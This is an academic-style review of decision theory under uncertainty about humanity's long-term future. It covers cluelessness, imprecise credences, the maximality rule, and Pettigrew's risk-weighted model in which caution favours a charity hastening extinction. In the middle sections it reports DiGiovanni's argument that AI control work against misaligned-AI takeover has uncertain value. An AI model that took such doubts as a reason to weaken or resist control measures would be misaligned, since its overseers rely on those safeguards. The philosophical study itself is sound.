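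Even if good and bad futures are perfectly symmetrical, the expected value of the future might not be zero. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), imagines a civilisation that spreads into clusters so far apart that no disaster can reach them all, with new clusters appearing at least as fast as old ones die out. The probability of ever larger futures then falls so slowly that the expected size of the future is infinite. If such a future is equally likely to be good or bad, the good outcomes contribute positive infinity to the expected value and the bad ones negative infinity, so the sum is undefined.

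To see why in a simpler case, let the future have size 2 with probability 1/2, size 4 with probability 1/4, size 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, and let a fair coin decide whether it is good or bad. Each possible size adds half a unit to the good side and half a unit to the bad side, and there are infinitely many sizes, so both totals are infinite. Kruus avoids this by assuming that the population levels off. But Wilkinson points out that even a tiny probability of unlimited growth leaves the expected value undefined, and proposes a stronger rule than expected value for comparing such prospects.

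### Predicting events and judging value

We can sometimes judge whether events will be good without being able to predict them. You may have no idea what a stranger will do next year, but you can be fairly sure they will try to avoid pain. Wilkinson applies this to the distant future. The model starts at a point after which nobody can make specific predictions. For simplicity, it treats good and bad outcomes as equally likely, but Wilkinson calls this unrealistic. A civilisation is more likely to try to make its descendants happy than miserable, and it will probably succeed more often than chance. Wilkinson accepts that a pessimist might expect bad outcomes to be more likely.

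Kruus warns that such principles may stop holding. That applies here too, but a principle that might fail is still some evidence. One could return to exactly 50% only by being certain that the principle is no evidence about the distant future, or by having an equally strong reason on the other side.

There is also some evidence that people can forecast some things decades ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, point out that Philip Tetlock's earlier study of experts did not show that forecasting beyond five years is futile, because it had no data on the question. They scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons, both of which change slowly. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89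 on the 25-year nuclear forecasts, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Many of the questions were easy, such as whether North Korea was more likely than Iceland to build a nuclear weapon, and the samples were small. Older forecasts are little help because they are often too vague to check, as the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy notes. So there is little evidence about how well people can forecast over several decades, and none about thousands of years.

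Whether the future will be good or bad is easier to forecast if it depends on something that changes slowly, as people's wish to live well might. But if most future beings have no power, it depends on how others treat them. That can change quickly, as the treatment of farm animals did when factory farming spread in less than a century. Poor forecasting is therefore a better reason for uncertainty about how powerless beings will fare than about how those in charge will.

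### Acting on a lean of 0.1 percentage points

Nobody can tell by reflection whether the probability of a good future is 50.1% or 49.9%. Two careful people who read the same arguments could easily give estimates ten percentage points apart, and so could one person on different days.

In ordinary expected value reasoning, the chance that more thought would change your estimate is no reason to ignore the lean. Suppose you expect that more thought could move your estimate to anywhere between 40.1% and 60.1%, with no tendency either way. Your best estimate is still 50.1%, and you should act on it. A casino also profits from a small lean, though its lean is larger than this one. On a roulette wheel with a single zero, it wins an even-money bet about 51.4% of the time.

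But a casino knows its odds from how the wheel is built and plays thousands of times, whereas humanity has one future and nobody will find out in time whether their estimate was right. A little wishful thinking, or a little too much attention to vivid stories of suffering, could easily shift someone's estimate by far more than 0.1 points. Sittler describes people who think they cannot reliably improve the quality of the distant future, and who are left to guess whether it will be good or bad. They must make a decision with astronomical stakes on very little evidence.

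An estimate deserves more trust when it is further from 50% and has a definite reason behind it. Someone who puts the probability of a good future at 60% because most agents want good lives can be off by five points and still be right that a good future is more likely than a bad one. At 50.1%, an error of a fifth of a point could make that conclusion wrong. Someone with an estimate this close to even has good reason to doubt its direction, and some philosophers conclude that such a person should not settle on a single probability at all.

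## The view that no single probability is justified

A person can have definite opinions about the future without naming a single probability that it will be good. They may be sure that 20% is too low and 80% too high, but think that 45% and 60% are both defensible and that the evidence favours neither. An imprecise credence of this kind consists of a set of probability functions. Each function assigns every possibility a number, following the laws of probability, and is a complete opinion that a reasonable person could hold.

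Each probability function in the set gives an action its own expected value. In the running example, the action cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and the future is entirely good with probability p and otherwise entirely bad to the same degree. If the set contains every p from 0.45 to 0.60, the action's expected value ranges from about −10^12 to about 2×10^12 good life-years. The functions carry no weights, so it is meaningless to say that the action has positive expected value on two-thirds of them.

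### Why a range differs from even odds

Ignoring the people now alive, someone who puts p at exactly 50% would consider the action and doing nothing equally good, so a sure benefit of a million life-years would make the action the better choice. With the range from 0.45 to 0.60, the same benefit raises the action's lowest expected value only from −1,000,000,000,000 to −999,999,000,000 life-years, which leaves the comparison unsettled. To settle it, a sure benefit would have to exceed 10^12 life-years, or 125 years for each of the eight billion people alive. The action saves 4×10^8 life-years among those people, which is far too few.

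Philosophers call a small bonus of this kind a "mild sweetening", and new evidence can be one too. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni describes someone who has studied whether a pause in AI development would lower or raise existential risk and can't say which. Part of the evidence is that nearly 34,000 people have signed an open letter calling for a pause. If the number rises to 40,000, every probability function in the set shifts slightly towards the pause, but some still count against it. By contrast, someone who had thought the two possibilities exactly equally likely would now have to favour the pause.

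Having a set of probabilities is also different from being very unsure what will happen. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, describes cluelessness as having no idea what to do, and distinguishes it from facing actions whose possible results vary widely. For example, a person can know exactly what a bet on a fair coin is worth without having any idea how the coin will land.

Many people seem to treat unknown odds differently from even ones. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, describes a problem by Daniel Ellsberg in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn at random is red than if it is black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Call the probability of black b. Preferring red to black makes sense only if b is below 1/3. "Black or yellow" wins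 with probability 2/3 and "red or yellow" with probability 1 − b, so preferring "black or yellow" makes sense only if b is above 1/3. No single value of b fits both choices. People who choose this way may be mistaken, but they are not obviously unreasonable.

### Greaves on simple and complex cluelessness

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that nobody can judge actions by their consequences, because the consequences go on for centuries and almost all of them are unknown. Mogensen illustrates the worry with a story about a boy who pulled another boy, reportedly Adolf Hitler, out of the Danube.

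Greaves accepts that even trivial acts have enormous effects. Helping someone across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive, and those children affect everyone after them. These effects don't fade with time, and they are very unlikely to cancel out. If each is equally likely to be good or bad, their sum behaves like a random walk, and its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects. But any such effect that helping might have is just as likely to result from not helping, so these effects make no difference to which option has the higher expected value. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

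Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be much better than those of another, there are reasons to think they would tend to be much worse, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example of giving away bednets to save children from malaria meets all three conditions.

The three conditions also fit well with the question of whether humanity's long-term future is good or bad, which Greaves does not discuss. People's wish for good lives is a reason to expect a good future, their treatment of farmed animals is a reason to expect a bad one, and there is no accepted way to weigh the two. Preventing extinction is a more direct case than distributing bednets, because it undoubtedly leads to more future lives.

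Greaves offers imprecise credences as one possible account of complex cluelessness, and says that the orthodox view may be right. On that view, each person settles on a probability and there is no further problem. Greaves also notes that the three conditions hold for many ordinary decisions, such as which job to take or whether to have children. Most people make these decisions without much distress, although the arguments on each side are inconclusive. Either they should be more troubled, or people who worry about the long-run effects of their donations should worry less.

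### The maximality rule

The rule "choose the option with the highest expected value" doesn't apply when each option has many expected values, one for each probability function in the set, so another rule is needed. Under the maximality rule, an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value on every function in the set. In the running example, doing nothing has the higher expected value when p is 0.45 and taking the action has the higher expected value when p is 0.60, so both are permissible.

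Mogensen applies the rule to a choice between donating to Make-A-Wish and donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets. Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on each treat for a seriously ill child, while the Against Malaria Foundation saves a child's life for about $4,500, by GiveWell's estimate. These direct benefits seem to favor the bednets, but bednets may also affect population, the environment and the pace of technology, which may slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction. By one of Bostrom's estimates, reducing that risk by even a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10^20 lives. Mogensen thinks that a reasonable person's set will contain at least one probability function on which donating to Make-A-Wish does more expected good, in which case the rule permits either donation.

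Mogensen then considers work aimed directly at preventing extinction, including extinction from AI. There is no good evidence that such work succeeds, and none is likely to appear soon, because the results would take too long to observe. Mogensen therefore doubts that the rule would require anyone to do this work, but says the question needs more study.

This argument would hold even if everybody agreed that the future will be good. Bostrom's figures count each future life as a gain, and the doubt is about whether an action raises or lowers the risk. In the running example, the two kinds of doubt have similar effects. If p is fixed at 0.60 and the action might do anything from cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points to raising it by 0.05, its value again runs from about −10^12 to 2×10^12. Someone who has both doubts gets the same range, because raising the risk does good on the probability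 functions where the future is bad. But learning whether the future is good would no longer be enough to settle what to do.

In *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, Buhler (2025) argues that Mogensen's paper understates the problem because it leaves out the questions on which people should be most clueless.

Other rules for choosing with a set of probabilities give different results in the running example. Greaves discusses maximality under the name "liberal criterion", along with two alternatives. Mogensen considers a cautious rule that ranks options by their lowest expected value.

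| Rule | Verdict on the running example, with p from 0.45 to 0.60 |
|---|---|
| Maximality: an option is permissible unless another is better on every function | Taking the action and doing nothing are both permissible |
| Greaves's restrictive criterion: an option is permissible only if no other is better on any function | Neither is permissible |
| Greaves's supervaluational criterion: where the functions disagree, there is no fact about what is permissible | No definite answer for either option |
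| Cautious rule: choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest | Do nothing |
| Average the functions with equal weight, then maximise expected value | Take the action, worth about 5×10^11 life-years |

Greaves thinks the supervaluational criterion best explains why such choices feel uncomfortable. If both options were simply permissible, the person would be like Buridan's ass between two equal piles of hay, and could pick either without worry. Mogensen prefers maximality to the cautious rule, which requires people to act as if the worst estimate were correct. In the example, the cautious rule forbids work against extinction if even one probability function puts p below 49.998%.

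Maximality has its own problems. Adam Elga describes two bets offered one after the other. The first pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. The second pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false, so taking both guarantees $5. If a person's probabilities for the claim run from 0.3 to 0.7, each bet has an expected value between −$2.50 and $7.50, and maximality lets the person decline both, giving up a guaranteed $5. Mogensen admits that defenders must either accept this or deny that a series of individually rational choices must itself be rational.

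The rule can also permit an option that no function ranks highest. In the running example, a third option might be to take the action at half the size and also waste a thousand life-years. At every p, either the full action or doing nothing is better than this third option, but neither is better than it at every p, so all three are permissible. Mogensen claims only that nobody has a clearly better rule than maximality, not that maximality is correct, and is inclined to believe that the usual recommendations about charities are true.

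### Considerations nobody has thought of

Greaves and Mogensen deal mostly with considerations that people know about but can't weigh. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, adds that some important possibilities have not occurred to anyone, and that people understand the others only in outline. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers an enormous number of different worlds, so anyone who puts a value on it is averaging over worlds they can't describe.

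DiGiovanni's model starts with a list of broad possibilities, including a catch-all for everything else. It divides each possibility into more specific versions and assigns each version a value. Because nobody knows how likely the versions are, the model uses a set of probability distributions over them. For example, a misaligned AI might fill all of space with paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of the territory. One distribution gives these versions probabilities of 80% and 20%, and another reverses the numbers. If paperclips are worth nothing, the takeover is worth 0.2% of a fully human future on the first distribution and 0.8% on the second. One action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every distribution, which is the maximality rule again.

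The ranges are wide partly because people notice the possibilities that interest them or that their friends discuss, rather than a random sample. Someone eager to act may mostly notice reasons to act. Suppose a campaigner for the welfare of digital minds realises that public sympathy for AI systems could help a misaligned AI gain power. The campaigner should then worry more about other drawbacks that nobody has noticed yet, but it is unclear how much more. Dividing the possibilities more finely helps only a little, because the number of categories grows exponentially with the number of features that define them.

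DiGiovanni applies the model to AI control, which means safeguards intended to work even if an AI has harmful aims. Such work is good in expectation only if the outcome it aims for is better than the one it prevents, and if it brings that outcome about without side effects that matter more. The sign of the future matters for the first condition. DiGiovanni argues that it is unclear whether a human civilisation spread across space would be better than one run by misaligned AI, especially given how little anyone knows about matters such as alien civilisations. The second condition is also in doubt, because control work could make AI companies complacent and so raise the risk of a takeover.

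In the worked example, AI control changes the probability of a lasting future under misaligned AI by between −2 and +1 percentage points, and the probability of a lasting future under benevolent humans by between −0.5 and +1 points. DiGiovanni says that these numbers are invented and that nobody has good reasons for narrower ranges. Even if everyone agreed that the benevolent future is worth 1 and all others are worth 0, AI control would be worth between −0.005 and 0.01.

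Uncertainty about the value of the outcomes can leave the answer unclear in the same way. Suppose instead that the work is certain to move one percentage point of probability from misaligned AI to benevolent humans. If the AI's civilisation could be worth anything from −0.5 to 1.2, the work is worth between −0.002 and 0.015. Confidence that a human future would be good therefore isn't enough to determine the value of preventing a takeover. DiGiovanni adds in *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness* that existing proposals for reducing extinction risk do not reliably reduce it, and that their effects on animal suffering are a further source of doubt.

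*Cluelessness: Summary of the argument* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) restates the case in three premises. First, to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need an argument that its total consequences are better in expectation. Second, if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such argument and should not force ourselves to make a best guess. Third, our understanding of the total consequences of any action is too coarse. It follows that, so far as anyone can tell, no action is better than any other on impartial grounds. This conclusion is much more sweeping than doubt about whether the future is good or bad, and the replies to it differ in which premise they reject.

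### Lewis's reply: fragile best guesses

Lewis, in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, agrees that there is a problem but thinks a single probability can express it. A probability is resilient if more thought or evidence would hardly change it, as with a fair coin, and fragile if more thought or evidence could change it a lot. Lewis believes that economic growth in poor countries is good for the long-run future, but expects that a week of study could move that estimate considerably. In Lewis's view, complex cluelessness means having a fragile estimate on a question that matters a great deal, and the proper response is more research.

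In the running example, suppose someone's best guess for p is 0.525, the middle of the range. Acting now is worth about 5×10^11 life-years. If research could first reveal for certain whether the future will be good, they could act only if it will be. Learning the answer first would then be worth 0.525 × 10^13, or about 5×10^12 life-years, roughly ten times as much as acting now.

Someone whose probabilities that the long-term future is good range from 0.45 to 0.60 should also favor finding out first. At every probability in that range, finding out first is worth more than acting now or never acting, with a value between 4.5×10^12 and 6×10^12 life-years. Maximality would therefore require the research too. This assumes that the research gives a certain answer and that the danger of extinction does not arrive before the research is finished.

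Real research would give only hints. A hint can always strengthen or reverse a decision based on a single probability of 0.525, but with a set of probability functions, the functions may still support different decisions afterwards. DiGiovanni warns that people may study the questions they can answer and end up as undecided as before, because the answer also depends on questions they can't. Research can also do harm, for example by taking money from something better. Lewis accepts that some questions are hopeless and recommends indifference towards them.

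Lewis also objects that a set of probabilities may never respond to evidence. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias, and your set contains every probability of heads strictly between 0 and 1. However many times you see it land heads, some function in the set started with a probability of heads so low that it still makes tails likely on the next toss, so the range stays the same. This problem is serious for very wide sets, but less so for a range from 0.45 to 0.60. Evidence that is about 1.22 times as probable if the future will be good as if it will be bad raises even the lowest probability in that range to 0.50. If the lowest probability were 0.01, the evidence would have to be 99 times as probable. The functions may also differ on whether a piece of evidence makes a good future more likely, just as people disagree about whether the end of slavery bodes well for digital minds, and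 then even a narrow set could stay divided.

Lewis argues largely from experience with forecasting. In December 2017 a forecasting website asked whether any other EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. Lewis knew little about politics in most of the 27 countries and answered 10% without doing any research. No country did, and the forecast scored 0.02 on the Brier scale, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.5. Across many questions Lewis averaged about 0.23, while the median forecaster averaged about 0.32 on the same questions. Someone who refused to give a probability would have had no view on bets that were in fact favourable. Lewis thinks that guesses about the long-run future differ from these forecasts in degree but not in kind, so they should also be better than nothing.

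*Should you go with your best guess?* replies that nobody has scored a forecast about the far future. It adds that guesses in some fields can be worse than chance, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that undergraduates did worse than random guessing and studies showing that people are overconfident about the stock market. Even for good forecasters, the evidence supports precision to perhaps two decimal places.

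If people could guess about the far future as well as forecasters guess about politics, two decimal places would be enough to distinguish a 60% chance of a good future from an even chance, but not a 50.1% chance. Lewis's record is therefore good evidence that people can form useful probabilities from little information, but weak evidence that they can do so when the answer depends on how beings unlike any today will live.

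### Whether the ends of the range are arbitrary too

If 0.525 is too arbitrary to act on, 0.45 and 0.60 may seem no better. DiGiovanni's essay concedes that the ends of the range are arbitrary. Beliefs have vague edges, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap of sand, and any formal model has to draw a line somewhere. The essay argues that a range is still less arbitrary than a single number.

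This is right in one respect. Suppose the range ran from 0.40 to 0.58 instead. Its average would be 0.49, and anyone acting on the average would now avoid the action, because the action's value would fall from about 5×10^11 to about −2×10^11 life-years. The verdict under maximality would stay the same, because both ranges include probabilities above and below 0.5. People who can't decide between two such ranges at least agree that the comparison is unsettled.

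The objection has more force when one end of the range is close to 50%. Maximality requires the action if the lowest probability is 0.51, but permits doing nothing if it is 0.49. Lewis makes the point more generally by comparing the set to a committee in which every member has a veto. If a set runs from 0.51 to 0.60, every function in it favours the action, but adding one function at 0.45 means the action is no longer required. Someone who used a weighted average and gave the new function 1% of the weight would only move from 0.555 to 0.554. Since people have poor insight into which functions belong in their set, a single doubtful one can determine whether the action is required.

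Lewis adds that people usually have some sense of which numbers are more reasonable, and that treating all the functions alike discards this information. DiGiovanni answers that the weights would also need a justification. If the evidence doesn't show whether 0.45 or 0.60 is right, it probably doesn't show how much weight each should have. A gut feeling that favours 0.60 is further evidence, and it may shift the range without narrowing it to a single number.

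Both sides rely heavily on intuitions about how wide the range of probabilities should be. Mogensen admits that nobody can prove how wide a reasonable person's range must be, and appeals to the strength of a widely shared intuition. Imprecise credences don't by themselves make a person clueless. An optimist can be very imprecise, with a range from 0.55 to 0.75, and still find the action better on every probability function, by at least 10^12 life-years.

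### Whether the rule permits almost anything

Critics also say that maximality permits far too much. For example, if p ranges from 0.45 to 0.60, an action that raises the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth between about −2×10^12 and 10^12 life-years. No alternative is better under every probability function, so the rule permits the action, although in expectation it would kill eight million people now alive. Some philosophers take results like this as proof that the rule or the imprecise beliefs behind it are flawed.

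Using a single probability does not avoid the difficulty. Someone who puts p at exactly 49% and maximises total welfare would have to take this harmful action, whereas maximality only permits it. Maximality also forbids some things, such as spending twice as much to get the same effect.

DiGiovanni's reply is that the fault lies in the goal and not in the rule. When people have ordinary goals, maximality gives ordinary advice. Nobody's set contains a plausible function on which wandering blindly into the road is safer than staying on the pavement. The rule goes silent only when the goal is the total welfare of all beings for all time, and it would be surprising if anyone knew how to promote that. In such cases people can choose on other grounds, such as a duty not to kill, or concern for those who are suffering now. The eight million lives are then a good reason to reject the harmful action,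 even though they are far too few to change the sign of the total. (One proposal, called bracketing, turns this into a general method by setting aside the consequences about which one is clueless.)

This answer is reasonable, but it weakens the case for preventing extinction. If the remaining reasons are duties to people now alive, the case is still strong but about 25,000 times smaller than in estimates that treat the future as wholly good.

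Several essays in a 2026 competition on DiGiovanni's argument address this point. *A case for ignoring unawareness* examines the pragmatic response that if the argument is right, there is no reason to choose one action over another, so people lose nothing by assuming it is wrong. DiGiovanni answers that they do lose something, because honesty and compassion remain reasons to act and may favor different actions than a guess about the far future would.

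*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, another reply to DiGiovanni from 2026, denies that impartial reasons have to come from an estimate of everyone's welfare. In its example, nobody knows whether habitat loss raises or lowers total welfare, because nobody knows whether the animals that disappear would have had good lives. The essay concludes that people should be modest about what impartial reasoning can establish, but can still have impartial reasons. If so, someone could have an impartial reason to prevent extinction without knowing whether the future will be good or bad. On the total view, however, the value of preventing extinction is its effect on total welfare, so this reply is available only to people who give up that view or add something to it.

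### Whether rough evidence still favours one side

Greaves and MacAskill reply more directly in the case of AI risk. They accept that total welfare is what counts but deny that the evidence about it is so inconclusive. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, they say that no reasonable set of probability functions includes one on which work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks this underestimates how often such work could backfire. The claim also depends on their assumption, stated elsewhere, that future lives will on average be clearly good. If someone's set includes probabilities of a good future both above and below 50%, then on some of its functions the same work does harm even if it lowers the risk.

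Lewis argues that a decision needs only the balance of probabilities, not proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a guess that is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong is better than no guess. This is correct if we know that the guess is better than chance. Suppose that people who judge the future to be good are right exactly 51% of the time. The action is then worth 2×10^11 life-years and is clearly the better choice. But if their reliability could be anything from 48% to 55%, the action's value ranges from −4×10^11 to 10^12 life-years, and it is no longer clear which choice is better. In a passage that Lewis quotes, Trammell suggests that guesses on a hard question may be no better than random until someone has thought about it for long enough, which could mean thousandths of a second or thousands of years. Lewis takes the forecasting record as a sign that the time is usually short.

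DiGiovanni answers that guesses about total consequences may reflect something other than the truth, such as which possibilities come to mind. DiGiovanni also notes that new considerations have repeatedly made interventions in this field that seemed good look bad. People who have been surprised like this several times should expect more surprises, but they can't predict their direction.

If coarse understanding rules out a best guess here, though, it may also rule one out in too many other cases. Richard Ngo has objected that ordinary decisions have the same defects. People choose careers without a precise model of the consequences or knowledge of everything that could happen, and few would call them clueless. DiGiovanni replies that the missing details matter only if filling them in in different reasonable ways would change the answer, as it does for total welfare but not for most ordinary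 choices.

*The Train to Arbitraryland*, another entry in the 2026 competition, doubts that anyone can say where understanding becomes too coarse for a best guess. It rejects the claim that people are clueless in all circumstances, since one can at least invent situations in which someone would be justified in preferring one action on impartial grounds. The premise about coarse understanding therefore cannot hold for every possible choice. Whether it holds for preventing extinction depends on the evidence about the future, and DiGiovanni's test is a fair way to judge that. In the running example, a person passes the test if every reasonable way of filling in the details leaves the chance of a good future above 49.998%.

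## The view that the worst futures deserve extra weight in decisions

Someone can be confident that the expected future is good and still decide against securing it, if they think the worst possibilities should count for more in a decision than their probabilities suggest. The philosopher Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, shows with a simple model that moderate caution of this kind can reverse the verdict on preventing extinction. (Giving suffering extra moral weight is a different step, which changes the values of the outcomes and leaves the decision rule alone.)

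### Pettigrew's model

The model has four possible futures. In the long happy future, 10 billion people at a time live extraordinarily good lives for a billion years. That makes 10^19 life-years, each worth one unit. The long miserable future has the same population and lasts as long, but most people suffer constantly, so it is worth −10^19. A mediocre future, worth 10^11, covers everything in between, such as a long future of mixed quality or a shorter happy one. If humanity dies out within a century, the remaining time is worth 10^4.

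Pettigrew gives extinction a probability of 1 in 100, the happy future 1 in 10^5 and the miserable future 1 in 10^7. The mediocre future gets the rest, about 99%. The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one because Pettigrew grants the optimists their argument from past progress.

Two imaginary charities can change these odds. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The paper's text gives this amount as one in 10,000, but its results come from a formula that uses one in 100,000. The other three futures gain or lose probability in proportion to what they already have.

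The Happy Future Fund therefore multiplies the probability of each of those futures by 1 + 10^−5/0.99. The happy future contributes 10^14 units to the expected value, the mediocre one about 10^11 and the miserable one −10^12, so the gain is

(10^−5 / 0.99) × (10^14 + 10^11 − 10^12) ≈ 10^9.

That is a billion years of extremely good life. Saving 100 young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years. By expected value, the Happy Future Fund is by far the best choice and the Quiet End Foundation the worst.

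### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that expected value leaves out a person's attitude to risk. Her example, in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), is a choice between law school, with a 99% chance of a career worth 1, and music school, with a 10% chance of a career worth 10. Failure is worth 0 in both. Music school has the slightly higher expected value, 1 against 0.99, but Buchak thinks a reasonable person may prefer the safer career, since they have only one life.

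Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement over it, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For four outcomes ranked from worst (u1) to best (u4), with probabilities p1 to p4, it is

u1 + r(p2 + p3 + p4) × (u2 − u1) + r(p3 + p4) × (u3 − u2) + r(p4) × (u4 − u3).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. For a risk-averse person, r(p) is less than p, as in r(p) = p^k with k above 1, so a small chance of something very good counts for less than its probability. With k = 2, law school scores 0.98 and music school only 0.1.

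Economists often explain caution about money by saying that each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. In *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, Stefánsson points out that this can't explain caution about utility itself, which Buchak's rule allows. Pettigrew needs this stronger kind of caution, because each good life-year in the model adds the same value however many there already are.

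The main evidence for such rules comes from a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, described in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2024). Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities to the prizes makes both choices maximise expected utility, but Buchak's rule can accommodate them. But people might also choose this way because they would regret losing a sure million, and expected utility theory could then fit the choices by counting the regret as part of the outcome. Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs have themselves argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational, a claim that *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2020) disputes.

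### How much risk aversion reverses the result

The table applies the rule to the four futures with k = 1.5, the level that Pettigrew uses.

| Future | Utility | Probability | Contribution to expected value | Weight at k = 1.5 | Contribution at k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | 10^19 | 10^−5 | 10^14 | 3.2×10^−8 | 3.2×10^11 |
| Mediocre | 10^11 | 0.99 | 10^11 | 0.985 | 10^11 |
| Extinction | 10^4 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.015 | 150 |
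| Long miserable | −10^19 | 10^−7 | −10^12 | 1.5×10^−7 | −1.5×10^12 |

The happy future loses more than 99% of its weight, while the weight of the miserable one rises by half. The prospect is now worth about −10^12, which is worse than certain extinction. The Happy Future Fund makes it worse by about 9 million units, and the Quiet End Foundation improves it by the same amount.

The Happy Future Fund is the best choice only when k is below about 1.41, and its advantage shrinks from a billion units at k = 1 to 110 million at 1.2 and 1.4 million at 1.4. A birdwatcher with a k of 1.41 would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species about as much as seeing 38 for certain. At a k of 1.5, the figure is 35. Buchak thinks a reasonable person can give the worse half of the possible outcomes up to about five times as much weight as the better half, which corresponds to a k of about 2.6 and a figure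 of 17 species. Pettigrew's level is well below that limit.

Risk aversion has such a large effect here because the happy future is very improbable. In the running example, the future is either wholly good or wholly bad, and humanity has a 95% chance of surviving. A k of 1.5 then raises the chance of a good future needed to justify the action only from about 50% to 51%, and even Buchak's limit raises it only to about 54%. Someone who thinks a good future is 60% likely can be very cautious and still want to prevent extinction. Pettigrew's argument should most worry people who think a wonderful future is very unlikely and rely on its enormous size to make the expected value positive.

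The model also treats the next billion years as a single gamble. Buchak notes that attitudes to risk matter much less when a gamble is repeated. In Stefánsson's example, a cautious doctor might refuse to give one patient a treatment that is equally likely to lower the patient's wellbeing by 1 unit or raise it by 2. But if 100 patients have independent results, the chance that their combined wellbeing falls is only 0.04%, so even a cautious doctor should treat them all. Similarly, risk aversion would matter less if the future consisted of many societies whose fortunes were independent. It matters most if one government or one AI system determines how everybody lives.

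### Changing the model's numbers

Pettigrew tests the result by changing the inputs. For k of 1.5 or more, the Quiet End Foundation remains the better charity for any initial probability of extinction and any change in that probability between 1 in 10^7 and 1 in 100. Multiplying all the utilities by the same factor, to allow for a larger population, does not change the result. If the extra beings exist only in futures where humanity survives, the case for extinction gets stronger, because the worst future becomes worse.

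The result is more sensitive to the value of the happy future. Great art and science might make it better without anything comparable making the miserable future worse. Pettigrew finds that at k = 1.5 this reverses the verdict if it multiplies the happy future's value by more than about 2.5, and at k = 1.6 by more than about 8. (The formula gives slightly higher factors, 2.9 and 9.)

The existence of intelligent beings might be valuable in itself, however they live. This would make both long futures better and might also reverse the verdict. Pettigrew replies that people value humanity for what it can do, such as creating things and caring for one another, and that in the miserable future it never does these things. Counting people's wish for humanity to continue, or a duty to earlier generations who worked for its survival, does not help either, because those people presumably want a future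 that is good on the whole.

The probabilities of the two extreme futures matter just as much. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund becomes the better choice if the happy future is about twice as likely as Pettigrew assumes, or if the probability of the miserable one is below about 1 in 24 million instead of his 1 in 10 million. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within a factor of two. If the probability of the miserable future is below about 1 in 100 million, no level of risk aversion within Buchak's limit favours extinction, because the nearly certain loss of the mediocre future then outweighs the risk of the miserable one.

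Pettigrew also considers the case where the Happy Future Fund spends some of its money on improving the future as well as securing it. The Quiet End Foundation could do the same, so the model includes this benefit for both charities. The spending roughly doubles the chance of the happy future and divides the chance of the miserable one by a number n. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund ranks higher almost as soon as n is above 1. At k = 1.7 it ranks higher only if n is nearly 5 or more, and at k = 2 the Quiet End Foundation still ranks higher at n = 9. Pettigrew accepts that the ranking is no longer robust in this case.

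### Whose attitude to risk should count

Pettigrew offers two ways to get from this calculation to a moral conclusion. According to the first, people should use the same attitude to risk in moral decisions as in their own affairs, and change only their goals. A moderately risk-averse person who accepts the model should then prefer the Quiet End Foundation, while a risk-neutral person should prefer the Happy Future Fund.

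Pettigrew's other argument implies that every donor should give to the Quiet End Foundation. He imagines a mountaineer leading seven others on a rope, who must decide whether to continue up a dangerous slope without consulting them. Five of the eight would accept the risk and three would rather descend. Pettigrew thinks the leader should descend, and concludes that when a decision might harm people, we should combine the risk attitudes of everyone affected and give extra weight to the cautious. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so on this view even a risk-neutral donor should choose cautiously on their behalf.

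Pettigrew doesn't specify how to combine the attitudes, but offers a weighted average of everyone's r functions as an illustration. With the model's numbers, this method would rarely favour extinction. If the cautious all have a k of 1.5 and everyone else is risk-neutral, giving the risk-neutral people 1% of the total weight is enough to make the Happy Future Fund the better choice. They add 1% of the happy future's probability, or 10^−7, to its weight, which is about three times the whole weight that the cautious give it. Some other method might avoid this, but showing that most people are risk-averse is not enough to establish Pettigrew's stronger conclusion.

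Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that other people's attitudes to risk should count at all. They see such an attitude as an idiosyncratic judgment about how to pursue one's goals. Someone who wants to do what is best for others has little reason to adopt it unless they are an elected representative or legal proxy. They explain the mountaineering case by a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. The same duty explains why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a consenting patient, even without knowing how cautious the patient generally is.

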